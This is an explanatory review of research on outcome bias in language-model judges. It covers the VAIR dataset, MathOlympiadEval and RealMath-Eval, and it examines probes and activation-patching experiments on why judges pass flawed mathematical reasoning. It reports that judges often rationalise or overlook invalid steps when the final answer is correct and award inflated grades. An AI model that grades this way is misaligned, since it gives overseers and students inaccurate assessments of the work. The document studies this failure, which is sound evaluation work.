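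New stories help, and Malberg and colleagues' generated scenarios are a step towards that. Hindsight tests with real events are harder still, because the model's training data may include the outcome even when the prompt leaves it out. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes this problem in finance, where a model can be trained on later articles reporting that a share price rose sharply after a loan announcement. Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkas might therefore not give a true baseline for a model, even without its ending.

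### Is the model imitating people?

Language models learn from human writing, so they might show outcome bias simply because people do. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests this kind of explanation for loss aversion. The experimenters gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B made-up results from a study whose participants either avoided losses or sought gains, then recorded which lotteries the models accepted. A similar test for outcome bias would give a model made-up results in which people rated decisions *higher* after bad outcomes. If the model's own ratings then reversed to match, imitation would be a good explanation.

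The existing vignette results do not fit well with the idea that models simply imitate human judgments. The 2023 models mostly exaggerated the human effect, and the reduced spread of their answers explains only part of the exaggeration. The twins had instructions to answer as people would, which should have favoured imitation, but they still showed no gap.

The training that follows a model's initial learning from text could have suppressed the human pattern. Zhang and Ma suggest that it may reward answers that are coherent and correct by the usual standards of rationality. But all four of the 2023 models had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences among answers, so that step alone can't explain why the ending mattered in one experiment and not in the other.

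### Trust in doctors, or attention to the odds

Toubia and colleagues wonder whether the twins trust the medical profession more than people do. They cite another survey question, about a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4.0% of the twins. Zhang and Ma found refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% in five other models.

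A model that judged only by the numbers would also accept the vaccine, and would approve of the bypass operation whatever the outcome. If a physician made a choice that was bad given the odds but turned out well, a model that favors doctors' decisions should approve, while one that judges by the odds should not. Neither version of the bypass story can separate these two explanations, because the operation is a reasonable choice in both.

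Attention to the odds might also explain why the two sets of results conflict. The bypass story gives the risk as a number, while the hindsight stories leave the model to estimate it. Zhang and Ma report that three of their models often answered a probability question with the base rate stated in the text, so models sometimes rely heavily on a number they are given. Perhaps the ending has more influence when there is no such number. Nobody has isolated this effect, and the experiments also differ in the age of the models and the questions asked. A direct test would use one story and state the risk in only half of the prompts.

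## Does the final answer change how judges grade the steps?

Language-model judges miss far more flaws in mathematical solutions that end in the correct answer than in solutions that end in a wrong one. The main evidence is the VAIR dataset. The two groups of solutions contain different kinds of flaws, so it is less clear how much of the difference comes from the answer itself. There is hardly any evidence on whether a wrong answer lowers the grade of sound steps.

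### The VAIR dataset

Sun, Yeo, Solar-Lezama and Tan built the VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning") dataset for *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, whose revised version tests nine models. They started from mathematics problems with sound solutions. Just under half were grade-school word problems, and the rest were harder competition problems. They then altered either the problem or the solution in one of four ways, kept the final answer, and checked the results by hand, which gave them 1,001 flawed solutions.

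| Flaw | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 256 | Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that he must have 20 trucks. |
| Missing premises | 258 | The problem asks only how many students are catching up on homework. The solution starts from a class of 24, a number that appears nowhere in the problem. |
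| Missing reasoning | 228 | In the problem about the 60-mile bicycle trip, the solution never subtracts the last 15 miles. |
| Shuffled reasoning | 259 | Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days. The solution adds 22 and 11 hours in its first line and only later shows where those numbers come from. |

The homework example comes from the study's grading instructions, and the other three are items from the dataset. For the circular solutions, the researchers had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write confident academic prose that states the answer without deriving it. They introduced the other flaws by deleting or reordering text.

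The study also has two control sets of 861 solutions each, based on the same pool of problems. One contains sound solutions with correct answers. For the other, Gemini 3 Flash wrote solutions that look like genuine attempts but contain an error and end in a wrong answer.

Each judge saw a problem and a solution and gave a grade from 0 to 3. A solution earned a 3 if it answered every part of the question "accurately and completely", a 2 if it had minor errors, and a 1 if it had significant errors such as logical leaps. It earned a 0 if nothing was correct or if it invented premises. The instructions were to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning, and they included six graded examples. Two of the examples reached the right number by flawed reasoning. One was a shuffled solution that got a 1, and the other was a solution with invented premises that got a 0.

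The analysis counts any grade below 3 as catching the flaw, so a judge gets credit even if it treats a serious gap as a minor error.

### How often models and people caught the flaws

The nine models were OpenAI's o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek-R1. Each could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. On the two control sets, every model gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers.

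They did much worse on flawed solutions with correct answers:

| Grader | Share of flawed solutions marked below 3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| People (grade-school problems only) | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| o1 | 25.2% |

The other four models fell between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When a model marked a solution down, it usually gave a 0 or a 1. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave many 2s (19.9% of the solutions).

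The judges gave some weight to the steps. A judge that graded only the final answer would give full marks to the flawed VAIR solutions as often as to the sound ones, since both have correct answers. Even o1, the weakest judge, gave full marks less often to the flawed solutions (74.8%) than to the sound ones (more than 90%). GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4% of the flawed solutions.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the misses, because the models wrote more text when grading VAIR solutions than when solving the problems, whereas people spent less time grading than solving.

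The human graders were 195 U.S. adults recruited online, all with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each kind, using the same rubric and examples as the models. No one saw the same problem twice. Graders earned $10 plus 10 cents for each correct item. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to discourage the use of AI.

People solved 80.8% of the problems. They gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions and marked down 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers. They marked down only 74.5% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, a drop of 5.8 points. For GPT-5, the same drop was at least 45.8 points.

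But the 74.5% can't be compared directly with the models' scores. People graded only solutions to grade-school problems, while the models also graded solutions to competition problems, on which they did worse. People also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, compared with 3.4% to 9.5% for the models, and a grader who marks solutions down freely will catch some flaws by chance.

One way to allow for this is to take the share of flawed solutions that a grader marked down and subtract the share of sound solutions it marked down. The difference is about 58 percentage points for people, between 42 and 48 for GPT-5, and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5. People were therefore better than GPT-5 at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but Claude Fable 5, the best model, was better than people even though it graded harder problems.

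### Which flaws they missed

Success depended heavily on the kind of flaw. The study gives exact figures by flaw for three smaller models whose weights are public:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

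The nine larger models followed a similar pattern. They caught most circular solutions, many struggled with shuffled ones, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 lead mainly because they caught more missing premises and shuffled steps.

All of these solutions have correct answers, so the answer alone cannot explain why Qwen3-4B caught 88.3% of the circular solutions but only 13.7% of those with a missing step. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* acknowledges this and argues that a correct answer causes judges to fail when it is combined with certain flaws. Because detection varies by flaw, a model's overall VAIR score also depends on the mix of flaws. A dataset with more circular solutions and fewer missing steps would have made every judge look better.

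People also struggled with missing steps, doing little better than chance. All written mathematics leaves something out, so a grader has to decide which omissions matter. None of the six graded examples shows how to treat a missing step. The judges in *LogicGraph* likewise filled in a missing rule themselves, so this failure also occurs outside arithmetic problems.

A shuffled solution contains only true statements, but in the wrong order. When GPT-5.4 graded the shuffled solution about Jake's 52-hour show, it called the order "not ideal", found no real logical flaw, and gave full marks. Whether or not the correct answer influenced that grade, GPT-5.4 failed to apply the rubric, because the instructions included a shuffled solution with a grade of 1. Some teachers would nevertheless agree with GPT-5.4 that the problem is one of presentation.

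The right grade for a circular solution can also be debatable. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to the one about Jeff's trucks, dismissing the jargon as unnecessary and crediting the solution with an equation that isn't in it. But the solution does include the statement that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make up the set of 60. That amounts to a check that 20 works, though the solution doesn't include a way to find it.

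A problem with a missing premise has no correct answer, so a judge can't solve it and compare results unless it has memorized the original problem or takes the missing facts from the solution. These problems make up about a quarter of the dataset, and they don't test whether an answer the judge can confirm influences its grading.

### Is the correct answer responsible?

The two sets contain different kinds of flaws, which seriously weakens the comparison. For the wrong-answer control, the researchers asked for arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas, misread problems and similar errors. These usually leave a false number or equation that a judge can find by redoing the calculation, but a solution with a missing or shuffled step may contain no false statement.

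The study includes an extra control for a different problem. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the solutions with wrong answers, so judges might have recognised its style and treated it as a sign of error. The researchers had it write 240 new solutions that imitated the wording and layout of the original sound ones, and gave them to five models:

| Model | Wrong-answer solutions marked below 3 |
|---|---|
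| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.8% |

These rates are still far above the VAIR scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.9%) and GPT-5 (51.6%), the two models with both figures available, so style explains little of the gap between each model's two figures. Style may have mattered more for Claude Opus 4.7, which missed 11.2% of the errors here and only 2.6% in the original control.

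But the new solutions still had the same kind of error as the old ones. In one, a customer owes £18,000 and pays £3,000, and the solution gives the remainder as £12,000. Any judge that checks the subtraction will find the mistake. The control shows that familiar wording doesn't keep judges from finding a false calculation, but it doesn't show how they would treat a missing step that led to a wrong answer.

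An experiment on four open-weight models did keep the steps the same and change only the answer, and many verdicts changed from "correct" to "incorrect". But as with the altered algebra solution, the wrong answer was itself an error that an unbiased judge could object to.

The rubric's wording may also have contributed. A 3 requires an accurate and complete answer, which a judge could take to mean that a correct result deserves full marks. This reading is hard to defend for shuffled steps and missing premises, since the examples give low grades to solutions of both kinds that reach the right number. It is more plausible for missing steps, which have no such example. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the four open-weight models still passed many flawed solutions when explicitly told that a correct answer does not excuse gaps.

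VAIR therefore gives strong evidence that judges often pass bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer. It gives much weaker evidence of how much the answer itself influences them, and the 46-point drop for GPT-5 probably overstates that influence.

### How often bad reasoning reaches the right answer

The researchers created the VAIR flaws deliberately, so the dataset cannot show how common such solutions are. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies flaws that models produce on their own. Its dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 olympiad or olympiad-style mathematics problems, each with a solution by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. Graduate students with competition experience decided whether every step of each solution was valid.

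Of the 204 problems, 146 ask for a specific answer and the rest ask for a proof. The models got 80.1% of the 146 answers right, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 58 | 0 |
| Flawed reasoning | 59 | 29 |

Flawed solutions reached the correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 30% in the earlier invented example of Bayes' rule. With these counts, learning that an answer is correct should raise the probability that the reasoning is sound only from 40% to 50%. A judge that treats a correct answer as good evidence of sound steps would make a large mistake on problems like these.

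The counts depend on a strict standard. The annotators treated a solution as flawed if it guessed the answer from a pattern or a few examples, and such guesses made up about a third of the flawed solutions in the dataset. The annotators also had the reference solutions and knew whether each answer had passed a preliminary check. This could have introduced some outcome bias into their labels, most likely by making them readier to find fault when the answer was wrong.

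Guo and colleagues also tested seven models as judges of whole solutions, scoring each model by F1, which combines the share of flawed solutions a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. The scores do not separate solutions with correct answers from those with wrong ones, but one part of the dataset, 56 problems from NVIDIA's OpenMathReasoning collection, comes close. Based on the published percentages, 26 of the 56 solutions were flawed, and 22 of those 26 had the correct answer.

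On these 56 solutions, a judge that called every solution flawed would get an F1 of 63.4%. Five of the seven models scored lower. o1 scored 20.0%, so it caught at most 6 of the 26 flawed solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 70.4%, which corresponds to catching 19 flawed solutions and wrongly flagging 9 sound ones.

Judges can therefore miss natural flaws in solutions with correct answers about as badly as they miss the artificial ones in VAIR. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it asked the judge to explain "how the proof correctly solves the problem" before giving a verdict, and that wording encourages approval.

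The same seven judges did much better on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, with F1 scores from 65.2% to 97.5%. None of the 31 solutions with a final answer had sound reasoning, and F1 tends to be high when nearly everything is flawed, because a judge then has few chances to raise a false alarm. So although more than half of the answers were wrong, the higher scores aren't good evidence that wrong answers helped the judges find the flaws.

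### Noticing an error and forgiving it

A judge can also find what is wrong with a solution and still grade it too high. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four judges (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) grade 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams. Each judge had the reference solution and a marking scheme that assigned points to particular steps.

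The judges' marks differed from the expert's by two points or more on 26.3% to 48.7% of the answers, depending on the model. By contrast, when a second person marked 50 of the answers, 82% of the marks matched exactly and none differed by two points.

Mao and colleagues describe four answers that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored far too high. In one, a student simplifying a trigonometric function wrote 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. The judge labelled this a major error but gave partial credit for later work based on the wrong function. It also noted that this function happened to have the same minimum as the correct one on the given interval. The judge gave the answer 11 marks out of 14, and the expert gave it 2.

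In another, a student found the correct area of a triangle but left out much of the required argument, including the algebra for the lengths of the sides. The judge acknowledged that the algebra was missing but decided that a mention of the law of cosines "implies this step was performed", and gave 14 out of 14. The expert gave 9. As with DeepSeek-R1 and the bicycle trip, the judge seems to have concluded from the correct result that the student had done work that was not on the page.

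But the judge was also generous to a student whose final answer was wrong. The student showed that the first three terms of a sequence fit a pattern, did not prove that the rest did, and then made a mistake in the final sum. The judge identified both problems but still gave 10 marks where the expert gave 5. The judge was more lenient than the marking scheme here, and a lenient judge will also give too many marks to solutions with correct final answers.

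Gemini 3 Pro Preview's grades were off by two points or more on 64 answers. Mao and colleagues attributed 26 of these discrepancies to disagreement over how heavily to penalise an error, 20 to gaps in logic, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. None of these categories distinguishes answers with correct results from those with wrong ones. The researchers also chose the four cases as illustrations, so the cases show that a judge *can* identify an error and still grade it leniently, but not how often this happens or how much a correct result contributes to that leniency.

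### Convincing solutions with wrong answers

Judges sometimes prefer the wrong answer, which suggests that other features of a solution can outweigh its correctness. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to the same problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The judges were open models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, so the exact figures are out of date.

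When both solutions were correct, the four best judges recognised this more than 95% of the time. They had the most difficulty recognising that both were wrong. When exactly one was correct, they did well if the correct solution came from the model with the higher overall score on that set of problems, but often got fewer than 20% of cases right if it came from the lower-scoring model.

Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly. The researchers could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts from simple features of the language, such as sequences of parts of speech, without following the mathematics.

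Another explanation is that these problems are unusual. If a strong model gets a problem wrong and a weak one gets it right, the problem may mislead the judge too. A judge that solves the problem and makes the same mistake would then see the strong model's wrong answer as confirmation of its own. Outcome bias can also work this way, with the judge relying on the answer it *believes* to be correct.

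Writing style might also explain part of the pattern in VAIR. Judges often pass solutions with missing or shuffled steps, which keep most of the sentences of a good solution, but they usually catch the circular solutions, which contain conspicuous jargon. Nobody has tested whether judges would miss more circular arguments if the writing were plainer.

### Do wrong answers lower the grades of sound steps?

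The supervisors in Rotterdam gave the same diagnostic reasoning lower marks when the patient got worse. A language-model judge might similarly give low grades to sound steps because they come before a wrong answer.

Complete solutions are poorly suited to testing whether the final answer changes how judges grade the steps. Neither VAIR nor the set of 146 answer-finding problems in MathOlympiadEval has a solution with sound steps and a wrong answer. But many wrong solutions start with several sound steps, so a test could use only the grades for those steps.

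The VAIR study's wrong-answer control is at most weak evidence that judges grade the steps too harshly when the final answer is wrong. Most models graded roughly 60% to 80% of these solutions as a 1, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded 43.3% of them as a 0. Under the rubric, a sound method with a minor calculation slip should get a 2, so the models were too harsh if many of the solutions had only such a slip. The study does not report the grades the solutions deserved, so there is no way to check.

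The closest example comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which examines the mistakes of an automatic grader called ProofGrader. One solution analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong final expression that contradicted its earlier reasoning, and ProofGrader gave it too little credit. The paper uses this case to illustrate double-counting, in which a grader withholds the points for several checkpoints because of one error and also applies a general deduction for a major error. This can reduce a partly correct solution's score to 0 out of 7 even if the grader assesses each step fairly.

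ProofGrader also made an error that a bias towards good endings would not explain. DeepSeek-R1 tried one approach to an olympiad problem, abandoned it, and then gave a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader gave a score close to zero because of the abandoned attempt.

Some judges are harsh whether or not the final answer is correct. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) reports that grading with its baseline prompt could deny credit for partly correct ideas. The prompt penalised missing justifications, ambiguous notation and incorrect intermediate steps, and nothing links the lost credit to wrong final answers. A test of whether wrong answers lower the grades for sound steps would have to allow for this strictness, since even the models in the VAIR study marked down 3.4% to 9.5% of sound solutions with correct answers.

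## Why does a correct answer change the verdict on the steps?

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* proposes that a judge often solves the problem itself, finds that its answer matches the solution's, and then overlooks or excuses a flaw in the steps. The paper calls this answer confirmation bias and looks for it in what judges write while grading, in their internal activity, and in what happens to the verdict when that activity changes. The evidence is good that the answer affects the verdict, but weaker that a matching answer stops a judge from noticing a flaw it would otherwise have caught.

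### What judges write while grading

Reasoning models write out their working before they give a verdict. The researchers had another language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, label each judge's working for its method and for how it treated the flaw.

| | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Independent solving | The judge solves the problem first, then compares |
| Method | Step tracing | The judge goes through the solution line by line |
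| Treatment of the flaw | Blind endorsement | The judge misses the flaw completely |
| Treatment of the flaw | Forced rationalisation | The judge notices something odd and invents a justification |
| Treatment of the flaw | Strict rejection | The judge identifies the flaw and penalises it |

For example, when GPT-5.4 graded the shuffled solution about Jake's 52-hour show, it began by noting that 19 hours was the correct answer. It then calculated Jake's viewing for each day (12 hours on Monday, 4 on Tuesday, 6 on Wednesday and 11 on Thursday) and matched these numbers to the ones in the solution. It commented on the "somewhat scrambled" order only after that, then excused it and gave full marks. Claude Haiku labelled this independent solving with blind endorsement. Independent solving fits, but GPT-5.4 did notice the order, so by the study's definitions its response is closer to forced rationalisation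 than to blind endorsement.

Across the dataset, judges grading VAIR solutions often solved the problem independently, and often endorsed or rationalised the flaws. Rationalisation largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. This fits answer confirmation bias, but the wrong-answer solutions also had more visible errors, which left judges less to rationalise.

Judges solved the problem themselves less often when grading sound solutions. This is harder to explain, because those solutions also end in correct answers. Perhaps judges tend to solve the problem when the steps are hard to follow, in which case they would be responding partly to the flaw.

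A judge can also excuse a flaw without solving the problem first. Claude Haiku labelled both GPT-6 Astra's grading of the solution about Jeff's trucks and DeepSeek-R1's grading of the solution about the bicycle trip as step tracing. But GPT-6 Astra checked at the end that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles, so the correct answer may still have influenced its grading.

Claude Haiku's labels are only moderately reliable. The researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with Claude Haiku on the method in 73% of them and on the treatment of the flaw in 75%. Always choosing the most common label would have given 62% and 65%. Claude Haiku also overcounted independent solving, the behaviour that the theory predicts. It labelled 47 of the 100 examples that way, while the researchers labelled 38. The researchers had labelled 18 of Claude Haiku's 47 as step tracing.

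The prompt given to Claude Haiku may have contributed to this. It defined independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer and then glossing over the student's steps. It had no separate label for a judge that solved the problem and then checked every step carefully.

Even perfect labels might not reveal why a judge reached its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that two judges were more likely to choose a response marked "New", but that judges' explanations often omitted such shortcuts. Claude Haiku could label only a summary for models whose developers don't release the full working.

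### Probing the judge's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each solution, just before the judge began its evaluation. They trained a probe to predict whether the reasoning was valid, using only sound solutions that the judge had passed and flawed ones it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions of these two kinds, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the judge had passed. The researchers concluded that a correct answer can corrupt the judge's internal representation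 of invalid reasoning.

But the probe may have learned to predict the judge's verdict instead. In its training examples, valid reasoning always came with a verdict of "correct" and invalid reasoning with "incorrect". A probe that predicted the verdict would therefore do well on similar examples and badly on every flawed solution that the judge passed. Activations can contain information about the verdict before the judge gives it. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used probes on four judges' pre-verdict activations to predict whether the verdict would change with the position of the answers, but cautions that this does not show the judges used that information. Training separate probes for validity and verdict could help distinguish the two explanations. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) takes a similar approach with judges of computer programs, training one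 probe for whether the program is correct and another for whether the verdict is correct.

The mix of flaws also differs between the solutions the judge caught and those it missed. If GPT-oss-20B's detection rates for the four flaws hold across the dataset, circular solutions make up about 42% of the flawed solutions it caught and about 4% of those it missed. A probe could learn to recognise the grand academic jargon of the circular solutions and then fail on solutions written in ordinary language. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) shows that a probe can reach perfect accuracy from a task's format alone. The VAIR researchers found that accuracy fell to chance when they trained the probe on random labels, but that check would not detect a reliance on jargon.

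They also trained a probe on all three groups, including the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had passed. Its accuracy on that group was still near chance, so they concluded that a linear probe can't separate those solutions from sound ones. Their results for individual flaws complicate this conclusion, because the probe identified 84.0% of shuffled solutions as flawed, while the judge caught only 22.8%. Even if the probe identified every shuffled solution the judge caught, it also identified at least 79% of those the judge missed. Its average accuracy could still be near chance if it did badly on other flaws.

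The researchers suggest that judges detect shuffled steps internally but pass them anyway. That is possible, but the probe may only be detecting that the sentences are out of order. A judge can notice this without treating it as a logical error, as GPT-5.4's comments about Jake's show illustrate. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the judge (66.4% against 68.2%), and the researchers accept that the judge fails to detect many of them.

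Another set of probes used the judge's activations at ten points during its written evaluation to estimate the probability that the reasoning was valid. When GPT-oss-20B passed a sound solution, the estimate stayed near 1, and when it rejected a flawed one, the estimate stayed near 0. When it passed a flawed solution, the estimate began at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The researchers interpret this rise as the correct answer gradually overriding the evidence of a flaw.

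The researchers had selected these solutions because the judge's verdict was "correct", so a probe that was picking up the coming verdict would have to end high. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that probes on a model's reasoning could predict the answer the model was about to mention far better than its final answer, although the final answer dominated in one test. The starting value of 0.5 is more informative. It suggests that the verdict on these solutions was less settled when the judge began to write, but it doesn't show whether the answer or something else then settled it.

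### Changing the answer inside the model

Probes show only what information is present. To test what affects the output, researchers use activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites selected activations with the saved ones. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", those activations carry information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English, so the language can't explain the change.

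The VAIR researchers took flawed solutions that the judge had passed and copied each one, raising the final answer by one. They ran the judge on the copy and saved its activations at the answer. They then ran it on the original solution and inserted the saved activations at the answer, so that the judge processed the answer as if it were one higher. After that, the judge wrote its evaluation as usual.

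| Model | Verdicts flipped by editing the answer in the text | By patching all layers | By patching one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

A flip here means the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect". The single layer was the one where the probes had been most accurate during the judge's reasoning.

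Patching all layers had almost the same effect as editing the number in the text, except in GPT-oss-20B. The similarity is reassuring, because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some patching methods push models into abnormal behaviour, which can make conclusions unreliable. But it also means patching all layers adds little to the much simpler experiment of changing the answer.

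### What the flipped verdicts show

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Here that difference is the wrong number, which is a new error. As in the earlier algebra example, a judge can reject the solution for that error alone, whether or not the judge is biased towards correct answers.

Sometimes a judge could find the new error without solving the problem. The experiment leaves the steps unchanged, so if the answer about Jake's show were changed to 20, the solution would still contain "52-33=19". The judge would only have to notice that 19 and 20 don't match.

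The new error also affects the labels Claude Haiku gave to the judges' working after patching. Strict rejection rose from near zero, while blind endorsement and forced rationalisation fell sharply. The researchers interpret this as judges becoming less inclined to excuse flawed steps. But they count the algebra verdict as a strict rejection, even though the judge objected only to the wrong coefficient. The rise therefore includes judges that found the new error but still missed the old one.

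Flip rates did not differ significantly between the four kinds of flaw. The researchers see this as evidence that a correct answer matters whatever the flaw is. We would also expect it if judges were reacting to the wrong number, which is equally wrong in every case. After patching, the probes' estimates of validity started high and fell as the judge wrote. If a correct answer made the steps look valid from the start, a wrong one should have lowered the estimates from the start. The later fall fits better with the judge finding the wrong number while working through the problem.

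The judges were told to reject solutions with gaps or invalid steps even if the final answer was right, so a judge that followed its instructions would have rejected both versions. Instead, with all layers patched, between 52.2% and 85.6% of the mistaken passes depended on the correct answer. The judges enforced a correct final answer more reliably than valid steps. The experiment does not show how many of the original flaws they would have caught without knowing whether the answer was right.

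The other passes, between 14.4% and 47.8%, did not change even when the answer was wrong. In one case, firefighters want to raise $6,300 and have raised $2,100 in three hours. The solution gives the total time as nine hours in elaborate jargon, without working out an hourly rate. GPT-oss-20B noted this omission but passed the solution because the answer was correct. When the researchers changed the answer to 10, the judge still called it correct and passed the solution. The judge may not have checked the number, or it may have relied on a mention of nine hours elsewhere in the text.

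Changing only what the judge is told about the solution would avoid the new error. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses this design for judges that compare summaries. It keeps the summaries fixed and varies their source labels, which are hidden, true, swapped or replaced by uninformative badges.

### Related evidence from logic puzzles

Syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion) provide better evidence that a true conclusion can make an argument seem valid. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so researchers can change whether the conclusion is true without introducing a logical error. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models to judge 1,280 syllogisms. One invalid example is "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines." The conclusion is true but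 doesn't follow from the premises.

When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy was:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model accepted more invalid syllogisms when the conclusion was true and rejected more valid ones when the conclusion was false. This is the closest evidence that a wrong answer might lower the grade of correct steps, though syllogisms are far simpler than mathematical solutions.

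Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the direction in a model's activations that separates "valid" from "invalid" is similar to the one that separates "true" from "false". Adding the "true" direction to the activations could change the model's judgment from invalid to valid. Models in which the two directions were more similar tended to show a larger bias.

The similarity could explain how a correct answer affects a judgment of the steps, but it probably can't account for the failures in the VAIR study by itself. When models reasoned step by step, the overall bias fell from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B, on a scale where 1 means that the truth of the conclusion completely determines the verdict. The judges in the VAIR study also reasoned at length, yet they still passed many flawed solutions.

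### Other reasons to pass a flawed solution

A judge may tolerate omitted steps. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from solutions to grade-school problems and asked four small or medium-sized models whether the answer followed. The models passed 78.0% to 98.7% of these solutions. The largest, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step, so it wasn't approving everything.

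Madiraju calls such a pass defensible when a reader can infer the missing step, because the question was whether the answer follows, not whether the solution shows every step. The experiment had no comparison group with arithmetic errors, so it can't separate tolerance of missing steps from the influence of a correct answer. It does show that high pass rates for solutions with missing steps are not specific to the VAIR dataset or its instructions.

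The judge may also repair gaps as it reads. The VAIR paper notes that reasoning models often correct similar errors when writing their own solutions. If a judge does the same while grading, it may assess its own improved version of the solution. Repair is hard to distinguish from answer confirmation in a finished solution, because a repaired argument normally leads to the correct answer. One way to separate them is to give the judge a solution that stops before the answer, for a problem it can't solve. If the judge still fills in the missing step, it isn't relying on a matching answer.

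School grading conventions might matter too, because the prompts told the judge that it was a maths teacher marking a student's work. In the patched firefighter example, GPT-oss-20B wrote that "the teacher might grade based on correctness of answer", although its instructions explicitly ruled out grading that way. Changing the setting from homework to a formal proof would show how much the teacher role contributes.

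Some small models seem to check solutions without using their own answer. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on simple addition. The models relied heavily on "consistency heads", components that compare the digits of two numbers in the solution. The models could often detect an error when the calculation and the final answer disagreed. But when a solution said "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", they usually missed the error because the numbers matched. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly classified only 12.4% of the test pairs containing such errors, even though it could calculate the right sum every time.

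These models did the check in their middle layers, before the correct sum was fully available in the later ones. Feeding activations from a later layer back into an early one greatly improved error detection. The models made too little use of their own answer, which is the opposite of the over-reliance in answer confirmation bias. Larger reasoning models can write down their answer and refer back to it, so the finding may not apply to them. But it does show that a model that can solve a problem doesn't necessarily use its solution when grading.

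### Is outcome-based training responsible?

The VAIR researchers suspect that judges focus on answers because developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct answers, but they did not test this. A direct test would have one model judge the same solutions, under the same instructions, before and after this training.

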